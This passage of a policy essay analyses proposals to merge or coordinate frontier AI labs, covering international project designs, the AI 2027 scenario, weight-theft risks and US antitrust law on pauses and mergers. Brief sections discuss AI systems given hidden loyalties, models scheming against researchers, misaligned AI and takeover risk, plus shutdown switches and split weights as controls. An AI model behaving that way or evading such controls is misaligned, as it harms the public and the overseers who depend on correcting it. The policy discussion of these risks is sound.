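The two forms of the Demis plan would affect racing very differently. A merged management could decide to wait. Labs that only routed their work through a central body would each keep their own shareholders and researchers. If that body paid most for the best model it received, the labs would race to supply it, much as they now race for customers. To stop this, the body would have to control what each lab trains as well as what it hands over, which would be close to a merger.

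### From CERN to a standards body

Chatham House recounts that scientists lobbied governments after the Second World War to create CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, which opened in 1954. For about ten years, Hassabis has compared CERN to the last stage of AI development. According to a listener's notes in *Demis Hassabis Google DeepMind the podcast*, he thought a "CERN for AI" was the best path for the final few years before AGI.

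Hassabis returned to the idea at Davos in January 2026, when an interviewer asked whether he would support a pause if every other developer agreed. He said he thought so, and described an international project in which scientists would complete the final steps together with philosophers and economists (*Hassabis on the future of AI*, 2026). He added that it would be "no use" for one company, one country or even the whole West to pause alone. His version would therefore need every developer to take part, which makes it much harder to arrange than a merger of American labs.

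Hassabis's most recent proposal, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, is far more modest. He asks the United States to set up a standards body like FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government oversight. The labs would remain separate and submit their models to it up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first. If the danger grew, the body could coordinate a slowdown. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that he wanted the body running by the end of the year and that he said the other lab leaders agreed in broad terms.

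So when Altman named the merger option after Hassabis, Hassabis was publicly promoting something closer to Altman's first option. He had also given up control of the lab he would be merging, having stepped down as CEO of Google DeepMind in August (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*).

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) considered both approaches. Major governments could create "a project that many current efforts become part of", or labs could agree to limit how fast capability grows each year. The company also expected the world to eventually need something like the IAEA for superintelligence. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* (2026) supports an international organisation that could slow frontier development, which also would not require a merger.

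CERN is an imperfect model for combining companies. Its founders were building machines that few universities could afford, and the physicists who joined had no competing products to give up. The AI labs already have their machines, along with customers and investors. A new laboratory would be another competitor unless governments closed or absorbed the existing labs.

*We can prevent AI disaster like we prevented nuclear* describes a proposal for a Multilateral AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which would be the world's only advanced AI facility. Nobody else could legally do high-risk research. This would end competition within the countries that signed, but a country that refused to sign could continue the research with fewer competitors.

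### Consolidation in *AI 2027*

A government could also order a merger. In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, China consolidates first, pooling its best researchers and much of its computing power because it is behind.

The United States follows in one of the story's two endings. Its leading company, OpenBrain, has slowed down after finding evidence that its AI is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers didn't intend. China is close behind, so the US president invokes the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence. He shuts down the AGI projects of five trailing American companies and has most of their computing power sold to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20 to 50 percent.

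This removes OpenBrain's American rivals and gives it enough chips to work on safety without losing its lead over China. It also leaves a small group of officials and executives in charge of the most powerful AI in the world. The labs don't negotiate anything, and the government in effect carries out a legal version of Altman's third option on behalf of the company that happens to be ahead. The scenario shows how quickly a national emergency could produce a single project, but it is fiction, so the plan's success in it is not evidence that it would work in reality.

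### One Western project or several

In a Forethought research note on whether the West should have just one AGI project, Davidson and Hadshar count either merging the existing projects or shutting down all but the leader as centralisation. Either way, one organisation would do all the pre-training. They don't count strict rules for several labs as centralisation. They expect centralisation to require heavy US government involvement, perhaps amounting to nationalisation.

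They accept that one project would reduce racing at home. But they compare it with several well-regulated labs, and they think regulation could prevent much of the damage from competition. Their conclusion depends heavily on this assumption, which they list among the ways they might be wrong. It looks weaker now than when they published in December 2024, because President Trump opposes limits on AI.

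A merger's effect on the race with China depends on the size of the American lead. Combining the labs' chips could speed up American development and lengthen that lead, which could let the US pause near the end of development without being overtaken.

Several things could cancel this gain. A large organisation is likely to be more bureaucratic and to try fewer ideas, and China might centralise too. As an invented example, suppose the leading American lab is six months ahead of China, and that pooling chips moves the new project forward by four months, bureaucracy sets it back by two, and China gains three by centralising. The lead would then be five months, shorter than before the merger. China might also try to slow the United States down, for instance by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips.

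A merged project could waste even a longer lead for political reasons. If a government justifies the merger as the way to beat China, its leaders will find it hard to announce a pause just when they are winning. A project that governments set up for safety might not have this problem, but Davidson and Hadshar think rivalry with China is the more likely motive.

### Concentration of power

Davidson and Hadshar worry most about what a single project could do with its power. Competing labs have to keep selling good models or lose customers. A project without competitors could sell weaker models at a high price and keep the best for itself, so everyone else would fall further behind.

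A single project would also be closer to the government. Several companies compete for officials' attention, but one national project could work directly with the president, and the project and the president would have less reason to check each other. If the project's leaders wanted to seize power, they could build secret loyalties into its AI systems, such as a hidden tendency to favour a few people's interests, and fewer outside experts would be left to discover them.

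Governments could limit what the project may do, as in Davidson's Pre-Training Project. But Forethought points out that these limits would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", so the people in charge could reverse them. Davidson and Hadshar ask what would stop a very powerful project from ignoring its own checks, and say they had seen no plan that answered this well.

They tentatively conclude that centralising would probably do more harm than good, mainly for this reason. They stress their uncertainty, and think the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the choice between them. Their conclusion also depends on their view that misaligned AI has a less than 10 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe. One commenter replied that if AI is likely to take control, it matters little how evenly people had divided power beforehand.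 That seems right but incomplete, since the authors answered that a worse race with China could also raise the chance of an AI takeover.

They also suggest using partial sharing to stop one lab from dominating. A government could make the leader sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best model. The leader would keep its newest work, and no rival could fall very far behind. This has the opposite problem to a merger. Keeping followers close protects people from a dominant lab, but in the simplest race models a close follower makes the leader cut corners.

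### How many chances to fail

One commenter thought Davidson and Hadshar had missed the best argument for a single project. Each new project is like a draw from an urn that contains safe and unsafe AI systems. Even if nobody is racing, more projects mean more draws, and one very bad draw could be disastrous. The commenter thinks attack is easier than defence, so having a safe system three months before someone else builds an unsafe one wouldn't help much.

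One author reversed the argument. More projects also mean more chances that some lab will work out how to build safe AI, and that lab can then publish the method, show regulators that its system is safe, or use the system to test everyone else's. To see how much the two views differ, suppose each project has a 40 percent chance of making its AI safe, independently of the others.

| Projects (illustration) | At least one succeeds | At least one fails |
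|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 60% |
| 2 | 64% | 84% |
| 6 | 95% | More than 99% |

Having six projects is far better than having one if a single success protects everybody, but far worse if a single failure ruins everybody. The author thought the first case was closer to the truth for current systems and for the next few years, but that this could reverse once AI can design weapons able to end the world.

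The commenter doubted that a lab would give a valuable safety method to its competitors. Months later, the commenter added that companies had released models that plainly lied, and that customers, including the commenter, used them anyway because they were more capable. The author accepted that this changed their assessment slightly, and had become more worried about racing. The author wrote that two projects were probably better than either one or six.

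That is a sensible compromise. Labs copy each other's methods, so they will tend to succeed or fail together, and the difference between one project and six is smaller than the table implies. The number of risky systems also matters. A merged lab that trains six dangerous models makes as many draws from the urn as six labs that train one each. A merger helps here only if its managers use their control to build fewer such models or test each one more carefully.

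### Theft of the weights

A single project would have fewer security systems to defend, and probably more money and government help to defend them. But it would also be a more tempting target, so foreign governments might try harder to break in, and start earlier, before its defences were ready. It could also have more weak points than the labs it replaced. Davidson and Hadshar give the example of a government replacing three labs of 100 employees each with one project of 1,000.

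A commenter used hypothetical numbers to compare the risk of theft from a single project with the risk from three labs. Suppose a thief has a 50 percent chance of stealing from the single project. With three labs, the thief has to divide the effort, so the chance at each falls to 33 percent. The chance of at least one theft is then 1 − 0.67³, or 70 percent. Three labs would be as safe as the single project only if the chance at each were below about 21 percent.

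This treats all three labs' models as equally worth stealing, which they aren't if one lab is far ahead. But in that case power isn't evenly divided between the labs either, and an even division was the main reason for keeping them separate. As the commenter noted, anyone who relies on several equal labs to balance power has to accept that a theft from any of them would be serious.

One of the authors replied that several labs need enough security, but don't need to match a single project's. The author expected that the US government could protect between two and five projects to the fourth level, and maybe the fifth, of a common five-level scale for AI security. The fifth level is meant to withstand the most capable states.

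Another commenter objected to comparing the two arrangements on the same date. If one project is faster, its model on that date is more powerful and so more worth stealing, but the danger comes from what the model can do, whenever it arrives. When both arrangements have equally capable models, the single project should be harder to steal from. The authors answered that China would still try harder against a national project, because its creation would show how much the United States thought was at stake. The objection weakens their case because it leaves them relying on how China would interpret an American decision, which nobody can measure in advance.

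### Would one project be slower?

One commenter, whom another appears to identify as the researcher John Wentworth, wrote that the most important effect of centralising would be a massive slowdown. For example, he said, many nuclear fusion groups were learning quickly in the 1960s until the field put most of its money into scaling up a single design, the tokamak, and progress nearly stopped. He didn't think the Manhattan Project was a counterexample, because almost nobody in the West had been working on an atomic bomb before it began.

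Others replied that fusion could not advance until magnets, materials and electronics improved, and that the field may have centralised because the problem was hard. Either way, fusion is weak evidence about AI, because its researchers had nothing to sell and depended on public funding.

A more direct argument is that one organisation with no competitor to learn from would probably make worse management choices than the best of several competing companies. An AI project's speed depends on thousands of these small choices, such as whom to hire, what data to collect and how to fix a failing training run. However, a monopoly could charge more for its models and pay researchers less, which would leave it more money for chips. Google combined its two labs partly to go faster, but it was still competing with OpenAI at the time.

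People also disagreed about whether a slowdown would be bad. Davidson and Hadshar counted it as a drawback because it shortens the lead over China. Wentworth seems to have seen it as a benefit because it gives everyone more time to make AI safe. One author replied that bureaucracy slows down useful work along with dangerous work, and that what matters is competent effort at the right moments.

A project that was generally slow could still rush at the worst time. But a single management can stop the project. If its researchers see a model scheming against them, they have one set of leaders to persuade, and no domestic rival gains from the delay. A regulator with power over several labs could also order a stop, but it would have to learn of the problem and get every lab to comply.

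### An Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) sets out a possible design for an international project, modelled on Intelsat, the organisation through which the United States and its allies built the first global satellite communications network. AGI would have mostly commercial uses, so a jointly owned telecoms business seems a closer match than a physics laboratory or a bomb programme. The main idea is to give other countries real influence over only a few decisions and let the United States run the project day to day.

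Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes a draft treaty. The nine founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, along with four countries that are essential to making advanced chips: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries could join later, including China. Voting power would be based on ownership.

| Owner | Share |
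|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| All countries in good standing | 10%, half of it divided equally and half by population |
| For sale to later members and to companies | 23% |

A simple majority would settle ordinary matters, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as which lab gets the contract to build AGI, what principles the AI follows, when to deploy a model and when to release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. Together, the United States and the other eight founders would have 67 percent of the votes, just enough to pass a major decision on their own.

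However, the voting rule could give the United States a two-thirds majority by itself. Companies' shares would carry no votes, so if companies bought the whole 23 percent, the United States would hold 52 of the 77 voting shares, or 67.5 percent. The same would be true at the start, before anyone had bought any of the 23 percent. The rules could prevent this by counting the 23 percent in the total. Otherwise, only the founders' rule would restrain the United States, by requiring the consent of five other founders. That rule appears in Forethought's summary but not in the draft treaty, so the smaller founders would be wise to insist on it.

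The design also includes physical checks to help stop a powerful project from ignoring its rules. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that shut down the data centres. The project would encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders, so that no country could use a stored copy alone. This would protect a running model less well, because a data centre has to decrypt the weights to use them.

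**Labs inside the project.** The project would hire one or more existing companies to develop AGI and would pay for much larger training runs. If it hired only one, the race would end once that company was chosen. Until then, every lab would want to look like the best candidate, so governments could make the race worse by announcing the plan years ahead. If the project hired several companies, they would keep competing for chips and for the next contract, though the project could set the pace for all of them.

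Members would ban other training runs above 10²⁷ calculations unless the project approved them. To get approval, a company would have to accept oversight to confirm that its model couldn't do much to automate AI research. The losing labs could therefore still build large models for other purposes, and they could buy shares in the project and profit from its success. This might make them less likely to oppose it.

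A country outside the organisation would receive a share of the profits, access to some of the models, and a promise that members wouldn't use AI to violate its sovereignty. In return, it could not train large models without permission or attack a member. A country that broke these conditions would lose all AI-related trade. In terms of the race model, the benefits make losing less bad, and the sanctions make competing less attractive.

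China would be the hardest country to satisfy. It could join, but only by buying a minority share in an organisation that the United States controlled. Otherwise it would have to trust the project's promise about sovereignty just as the project was gaining the power to break it. China might accept if it thought it was certain to lose a race. If it was only a few months behind, it would probably prefer to race, as followers do in Stafford and Trager's model.

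The United States would also have to be willing to join. Forethought suggests that joining would bring the country money, foreign researchers and a secure supply of chips, and that countries making essential chip equipment could threaten to withhold it. These threats would be far more believable if governments expected superintelligence soon. The note's author still tentatively favours the plan but has become more hesitant since writing the note, partly because ordinary commercial incentives now seem more likely to solve AI misalignment.

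### Spreading ownership and keeping the companies

Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote the 2013 race model, lists Intelsat, CERN and a national "Manhattan project for AI" among the existing proposals and offers an alternative he calls Open Global Investment. One or more companies would develop AGI under government regulation, and people and funds worldwide could buy shares in them. The companies wouldn't have to merge or exchange technology. Part of this may happen without a plan, since OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public when Altman spoke to his staff.

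How far open investment would reduce racing depends on which shares people own, since it lets them spread their money across all the labs but doesn't require it. Someone with 1 percent of every lab has nothing to gain when one lab takes $100 of profit from another, because the gain and the loss are both $1. Someone who owns shares in only one lab still wants that lab to win.

Thinly spread shares would also do little to calm an outside rival. In the 2013 race model, a leader that is 0.3 ahead can keep its lead at a safety level of 0.3. If its rival owns 27 percent of it, as Microsoft does of OpenAI, that level rises to 0.41. If the rival were a foreign government with only a 2 percent stake, the level would rise to just 0.31. A foreign government would need a large stake to make a real difference, and the host country might not allow that. The foreign government would also have to believe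 that the host country would honour its shares after the lab had built AGI.

The proposal would spread profits more widely than a national project. It would do less to spread power, because millions of small shareholders can't easily overrule a company's management, and the government that regulates the lab would have more influence than any of them. Separate companies could still expose each other's failures. But Google Brain and DeepMind competed despite having the same shareholders, and these companies might too, especially if each rewards its managers with its own shares.

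## What competition law allows

US competition (antitrust) law would apply to a merger of the leading American labs and to many agreements between labs that stay separate. As Felstead explains, it has three main parts. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements "in restraint of trade", section 2 bans gaining or keeping a monopoly by improper means, and section 7 of the Clayton Act bans mergers that harm competition.

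The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission enforce these laws. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs can also sue, and a private plaintiff who wins can normally collect three times their losses. So even a sympathetic administration can't guarantee that a lab won't be sued.

### Automatic illegality and the rule of reason

Section 1 covers only agreements. A lab that slows down by itself doesn't break it, even if rivals see this and slow down too.

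If companies did make an agreement, a court judges it in one of two ways. Agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output are usually automatically illegal, or "illegal per se". The plaintiff only has to prove that the agreement existed, and the companies can't defend it by showing that they meant well or that it did some good. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. A court would consider those benefits in an agreement between AI labs only if it applied the rule of reason.

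### Exchanging safety findings

Labs can exchange jailbreaks, testing methods or incident reports at fairly low legal risk. Felstead thinks courts would probably uphold most such exchanges under the rule of reason. The main risk is that labs also reveal commercially sensitive information. If a lab tells a rival that it will finish fixing a fault in March, the rival also learns roughly when the model will go on sale. Competitors who know each other's release dates and price plans can compete less hard without agreeing to. Access to an unreleased model could reveal as much, so labs would be wise to keep their sales staff out of these exchanges.

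The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research some extra protection. Congress passed the first version in 1984, three years before chipmakers founded SEMATECH, and later extended it to joint production and to organisations that set standards. Companies in a qualifying joint venture get three benefits:

- Courts must judge the venture under the rule of reason.
- If the companies have notified the Justice Department and the FTC, a plaintiff who wins can collect only the actual loss, not three times as much.
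- The companies can sometimes recover their legal fees if they win.

The act doesn't exempt ventures from competition law, so one that does more harm than good to competition would still lose in court. The act covers experiments, testing and the exchange of research information, which Felstead thinks would include labs designing safety tests together. It doesn't cover exchanges of information about prices, costs or marketing that the research doesn't reasonably need, or agreements that restrict what members sell or divide a market between them. The first benefit applies only to people making or carrying out a contract, so informal calls between two safety teams might not qualify. Labs could avoid this problem by signing a short agreement first.

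The act protects a standards organisation, but not the companies that take part in it. To qualify, the organisation needs open procedures, a balance of interests and a way to appeal. The Standards Authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning might not qualify if the three labs ran it for themselves, so they have a legal reason to let smaller rivals in.

Felstead would go further and exempt exchanges about AI risk entirely. The model is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempted companies that exchange information about cyber threats to prevent or limit them. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for "frontier model risk". In July 2026, Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced a bill to give AI labs antitrust exemptions for safety work, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*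 (Yildirim, 2026).

An exemption like this would mostly give labs certainty about something they can probably do already. Yildirim notes that some experts think the government's existing guidance on cybersecurity also covers AI safety. Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that labs have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. But a company's lawyers may advise against an exchange that would probably survive a lawsuit, because the lawsuit could take years.

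### Sharing code or weights

A licence is an ordinary commercial contract, so a court would normally judge one under the rule of reason, but its terms could still cause legal trouble. Two labs might share weights and agree not to sell their safest models below a certain price, so that both can afford safety research. Felstead warns that a court could treat this as price fixing, whatever the labs did with the money. An agreement that one lab would sell to businesses and the other to consumers, to avoid duplicating work, would be market division.

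A restriction is easier to defend if it is part of a real joint project. In guidelines published in 2000, the two agencies said they would apply the rule of reason to a restriction that such a project reasonably needed, even if it would otherwise be automatically illegal. Microsoft's former promise not to pursue AGI without OpenAI was probably easier to defend because it came with a licence and a large investment. If OpenAI had simply paid Microsoft to stay out, the deal would have looked like a company buying off a competitor.

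The joint research act also covers production, so it could protect two labs that trained one base model together. It generally doesn't protect an agreement that makes members share technology from outside the venture or stops them from doing other research. Stafford and Trager's bargain would do both, because the leader shares its older discoveries and the follower gives up its own research. The act therefore generally wouldn't protect the follower's promise to stop its research, which is the part of the bargain that slows the race.

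European law makes a similar distinction. A 2023 EU regulation exempts many joint research agreements from the general ban on anticompetitive agreements, on the reasoning that companies with complementary skills can develop better products together. Competing companies normally qualify only if their combined market share is 25 percent or less, and all of them must have access to the final results. The exemption doesn't cover agreements that fix prices, limit output or stop a partner from doing unrelated research. Labs above the 25 percent limit can still defend their project, but they have to prove that its benefits outweigh its harm. Any agreement that affects the European market has to satisfy these rules as well as the American ones.

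### Agreeing to pause

An agreement to delay models or limit what they can do is the riskiest of the looser forms of cooperation, because a court could see it as competitors limiting output. Felstead examines a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a lab stops work on any model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities and tells the other labs, which then stop similar work. All of them resume once they have met agreed safety thresholds. The legal risk depends on what obliges the other labs to stop.

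| Version | What makes the labs stop | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Contract between the labs | A promise to each other | High, possibly automatic illegality |
| Shared auditor | Each lab's own contract with the same auditor | In between |
| Law or regulation | A legal duty | None |

With a shared auditor, one lab's failed test still stops another lab's work. The labs could ask a court to apply the rule of reason if the auditor was independent and had no discretion over the results. They might cite *NCAA v. Board of Regents*, a 1984 case about limits on televised college football. The Supreme Court applied the rule of reason there because sports teams can't sell a competition without agreeing on some rules, but it struck the limits down. This comparison doesn't help the labs much, since each can sell AI models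 without an agreement with the others.

Persuading a court to apply the rule of reason might not be enough either. In 1978 an engineering association defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court by arguing that price competition would lead to poor engineering and endanger the public. The court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) suggests that a court might be more lenient with AI labs, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought anything from them. The scale is different, but a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer, so the court has already rejected a version of this argument.

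Labs are more likely to keep an agreement to pause if it has clear triggers, inspections and penalties for cheating. But these terms would also make the agreement easier to prosecute than a vague understanding, because they would show a court exactly what the competitors had agreed.

OpenAI's Charter has the same problem. If OpenAI decided alone to stop competing with a leading rival, there would be no agreement. But OpenAI has also promised to assist that rival, and the rival would have to accept the help. Felstead thinks the arrangement could count as an illegal agreement to limit output, depending on the details. One proposed remedy is to amend the joint research act to cover pauses tied to specific dangers, if the process is transparent, limited in time and open to review.

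Labs may already be able to cooperate under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies when it finds a possible threat to national defence. The attorney general must consult the head of the FTC and find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would reasonably achieve the agreement's purpose. Officials attend the meetings, and the agreement expires after five years unless they renew it. Companies have a defence against antitrust suits, including private ones, for actions within the agreement's scope, unless they acted in order to violate antitrust law. The government used section 708 in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic.

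A joint programme to test AI models for hacking or biological weapons risks would fit section 708 fairly well. A general slowdown would be harder to present as a contribution to national defence, particularly to officials who see faster AI development as a way to stay ahead of China.

### The dispute over an exemption

The legal question became urgent in September 2026, when the heads of several labs publicly called for slower development. In the September essay, Amodei asked the government to mediate talks between labs "or at least enable" them by issuing a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or a new law to begin, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

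OpenAI's comparison of the labs to airlines works for sharing safety findings but not for agreeing on the pace of development. Airlines can warn each other about a faulty part, but they can't agree to run fewer flights. OpenAI is probably right that it can discuss jailbreaks and test methods without an antitrust waiver, and Amodei has good reason to want one before the labs discuss how fast each will build.

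Critics suspect that the labs want protection from competitors. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, called the plan "a cartel by another name". Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a "ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, said that companies asking for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time set off "all of my alarm bells". Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The waiver Amodei described is much narrower.

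Ferguson's objection is serious. If regulation kept new companies out while an exemption let the existing ones stop competing, the combination would be very profitable for the existing companies. The objection is much weaker against an exemption that only lets labs exchange information about dangers, because each lab would be as free as before to build and sell.

On September 18, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of paying customers. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, making subscriptions less valuable. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on press reports and executives' public statements. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other leaders' replies as acceptance. They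 also cite his request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk.

The plaintiffs have difficulty showing that the labs made an agreement. Executives who praise an essay haven't necessarily promised each other anything, and none of the statements the complaint is known to rely on sets a date or a limit for a particular model. The Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that similar behavior by companies isn't enough to show a conspiracy. Companies are generally free to lobby together for new laws, and the plaintiffs say they don't object to that. But the suit could discourage cooperation even if it fails, since other labs have now seen that a public call for restraint can lead to a claim for triple damages.

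### Guidance and new bills

The agencies could reduce this uncertainty by explaining what they would allow. Their 2000 guidelines included "safety zones" for joint projects that they presumed lawful. One covered companies with a combined market share of 20 percent or less, and another covered joint research if at least three other independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes. Felstead doubts that these zones would have helped frontier labs. Two labs might have qualified under the research test if three others were close behind them, but a project that included all the leaders would not have.

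The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, saying they were out of date. Ferguson, then an ordinary FTC commissioner, voted against the withdrawal (Felstead, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, 2026). Guidance may therefore be easier to get from the FTC than an exemption. By June 2026 the agencies had opened a public inquiry into new guidelines, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reported in July that they were working on an update.

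In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts how the law should treat rival labs that agree to slow down. Most opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another said that if agencies start weighing safety against competition, they will face requests to weigh every other social goal too.

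Several panellists suggested that labs ask the Justice Department for a business review letter. A company describes its plan, and the department replies that it doesn't currently intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it won't say. A favourable letter is useful but doesn't bind the department permanently or stop private lawsuits. If the department declines to answer, the labs may be worse off than before they asked, because they have described a questionable plan to the people who might prosecute them.

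Congress could settle the matter, since labs that pause because a law requires it aren't conspiring. Under the kind of law that Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), the labs wouldn't have to agree among themselves to stop. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier that year, but Congress hadn't enacted one when the subscribers sued. In September OpenAI was backing the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits of the top labs, and a Senate proposal that would reportedly let the commerce secretary send government auditors to test models. The Senate majority leader, John Thune, said it would be hard to pass anything soon.

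### Merging

Section 7 of the Clayton Act forbids a merger whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition", so the government can challenge a merger before any harm appears. Companies planning a large merger must notify the antitrust agencies in advance and can't start acting as one company during the waiting period. Section 7 also applies to buying part of a rival, so labs that bought large stakes in each other to reduce their rivalry could face a challenge.

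To judge how concentrated a market is, the agencies use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of every company's percentage share. A market with one company scores 100², or 10,000. When companies with shares a and b merge, the index rises by

(a + b)² − a² − b² = 2ab

The agencies issued merger guidelines in 2023 and kept them after President Trump returned to office. Under these guidelines, they presume that a merger is illegal if it raises the index by more than 100 and either leaves the index above 1,800 or creates a company with more than 30 percent of the market.

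Suppose five labs have market shares of 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 percent. The index is 900 + 625 + 400 + 225 + 100 = 2,250, so the market is already highly concentrated.

| Merger (illustration) | Combined share | Rise in the index | Index afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two largest labs | 55% | 1,500 | 3,750 |
| The three largest labs | 75% | 3,700 | 5,950 |
| The two smallest labs | 25% | 300 | 2,550 |

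The agencies would presume all three mergers illegal, including the one between the two smallest labs. In a market this concentrated, a lab with a 10 percent market share could buy a rival with a share of at most 5 percent without triggering the presumption.

The labs could try to overturn the presumption in court. They would probably argue that the market includes open-weight models that customers run themselves, which would make the labs' shares look much smaller. They could also argue that the merger would bring benefits they couldn't get otherwise. But the safety benefit they would claim is that the combined lab would be under less pressure to release models quickly. For customers, that would mean fewer or later models, which is very close to the harm that section 7 exists to prevent.

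### Whether the law pushes labs to merge

Antitrust law most readily allows labs to exchange safety findings. It also tends to allow licences and joint training, as long as the labs keep competing for customers. It is likely to prohibit a private agreement to pause or a merger of the leading labs, the two arrangements that would do the most to slow a race.

Labs that want to slow down together would be legally safer as one company, if they were allowed to merge. Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements between separate parties, and the Supreme Court held in *Copperweld v. Independence Tube* (1984) that a parent company can't conspire with a subsidiary it wholly owns. Google's managers can therefore delay a model for all of Google DeepMind without violating Section 1, while two independent labs that agreed on the same delay could face triple damages.

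The largest labs would find it hard to get permission to merge, so on balance the law pushes them towards sharing safety findings and asking Congress for rules instead. An administration that wanted a national champion could decline to challenge a merger, although states and private plaintiffs could still sue. The labs would then have a strong incentive to promise faster progress and cheaper products, the benefits that courts and officials are most likely to accept. As a result, the merger with the best chance of approval might be one that speeds up AI development.
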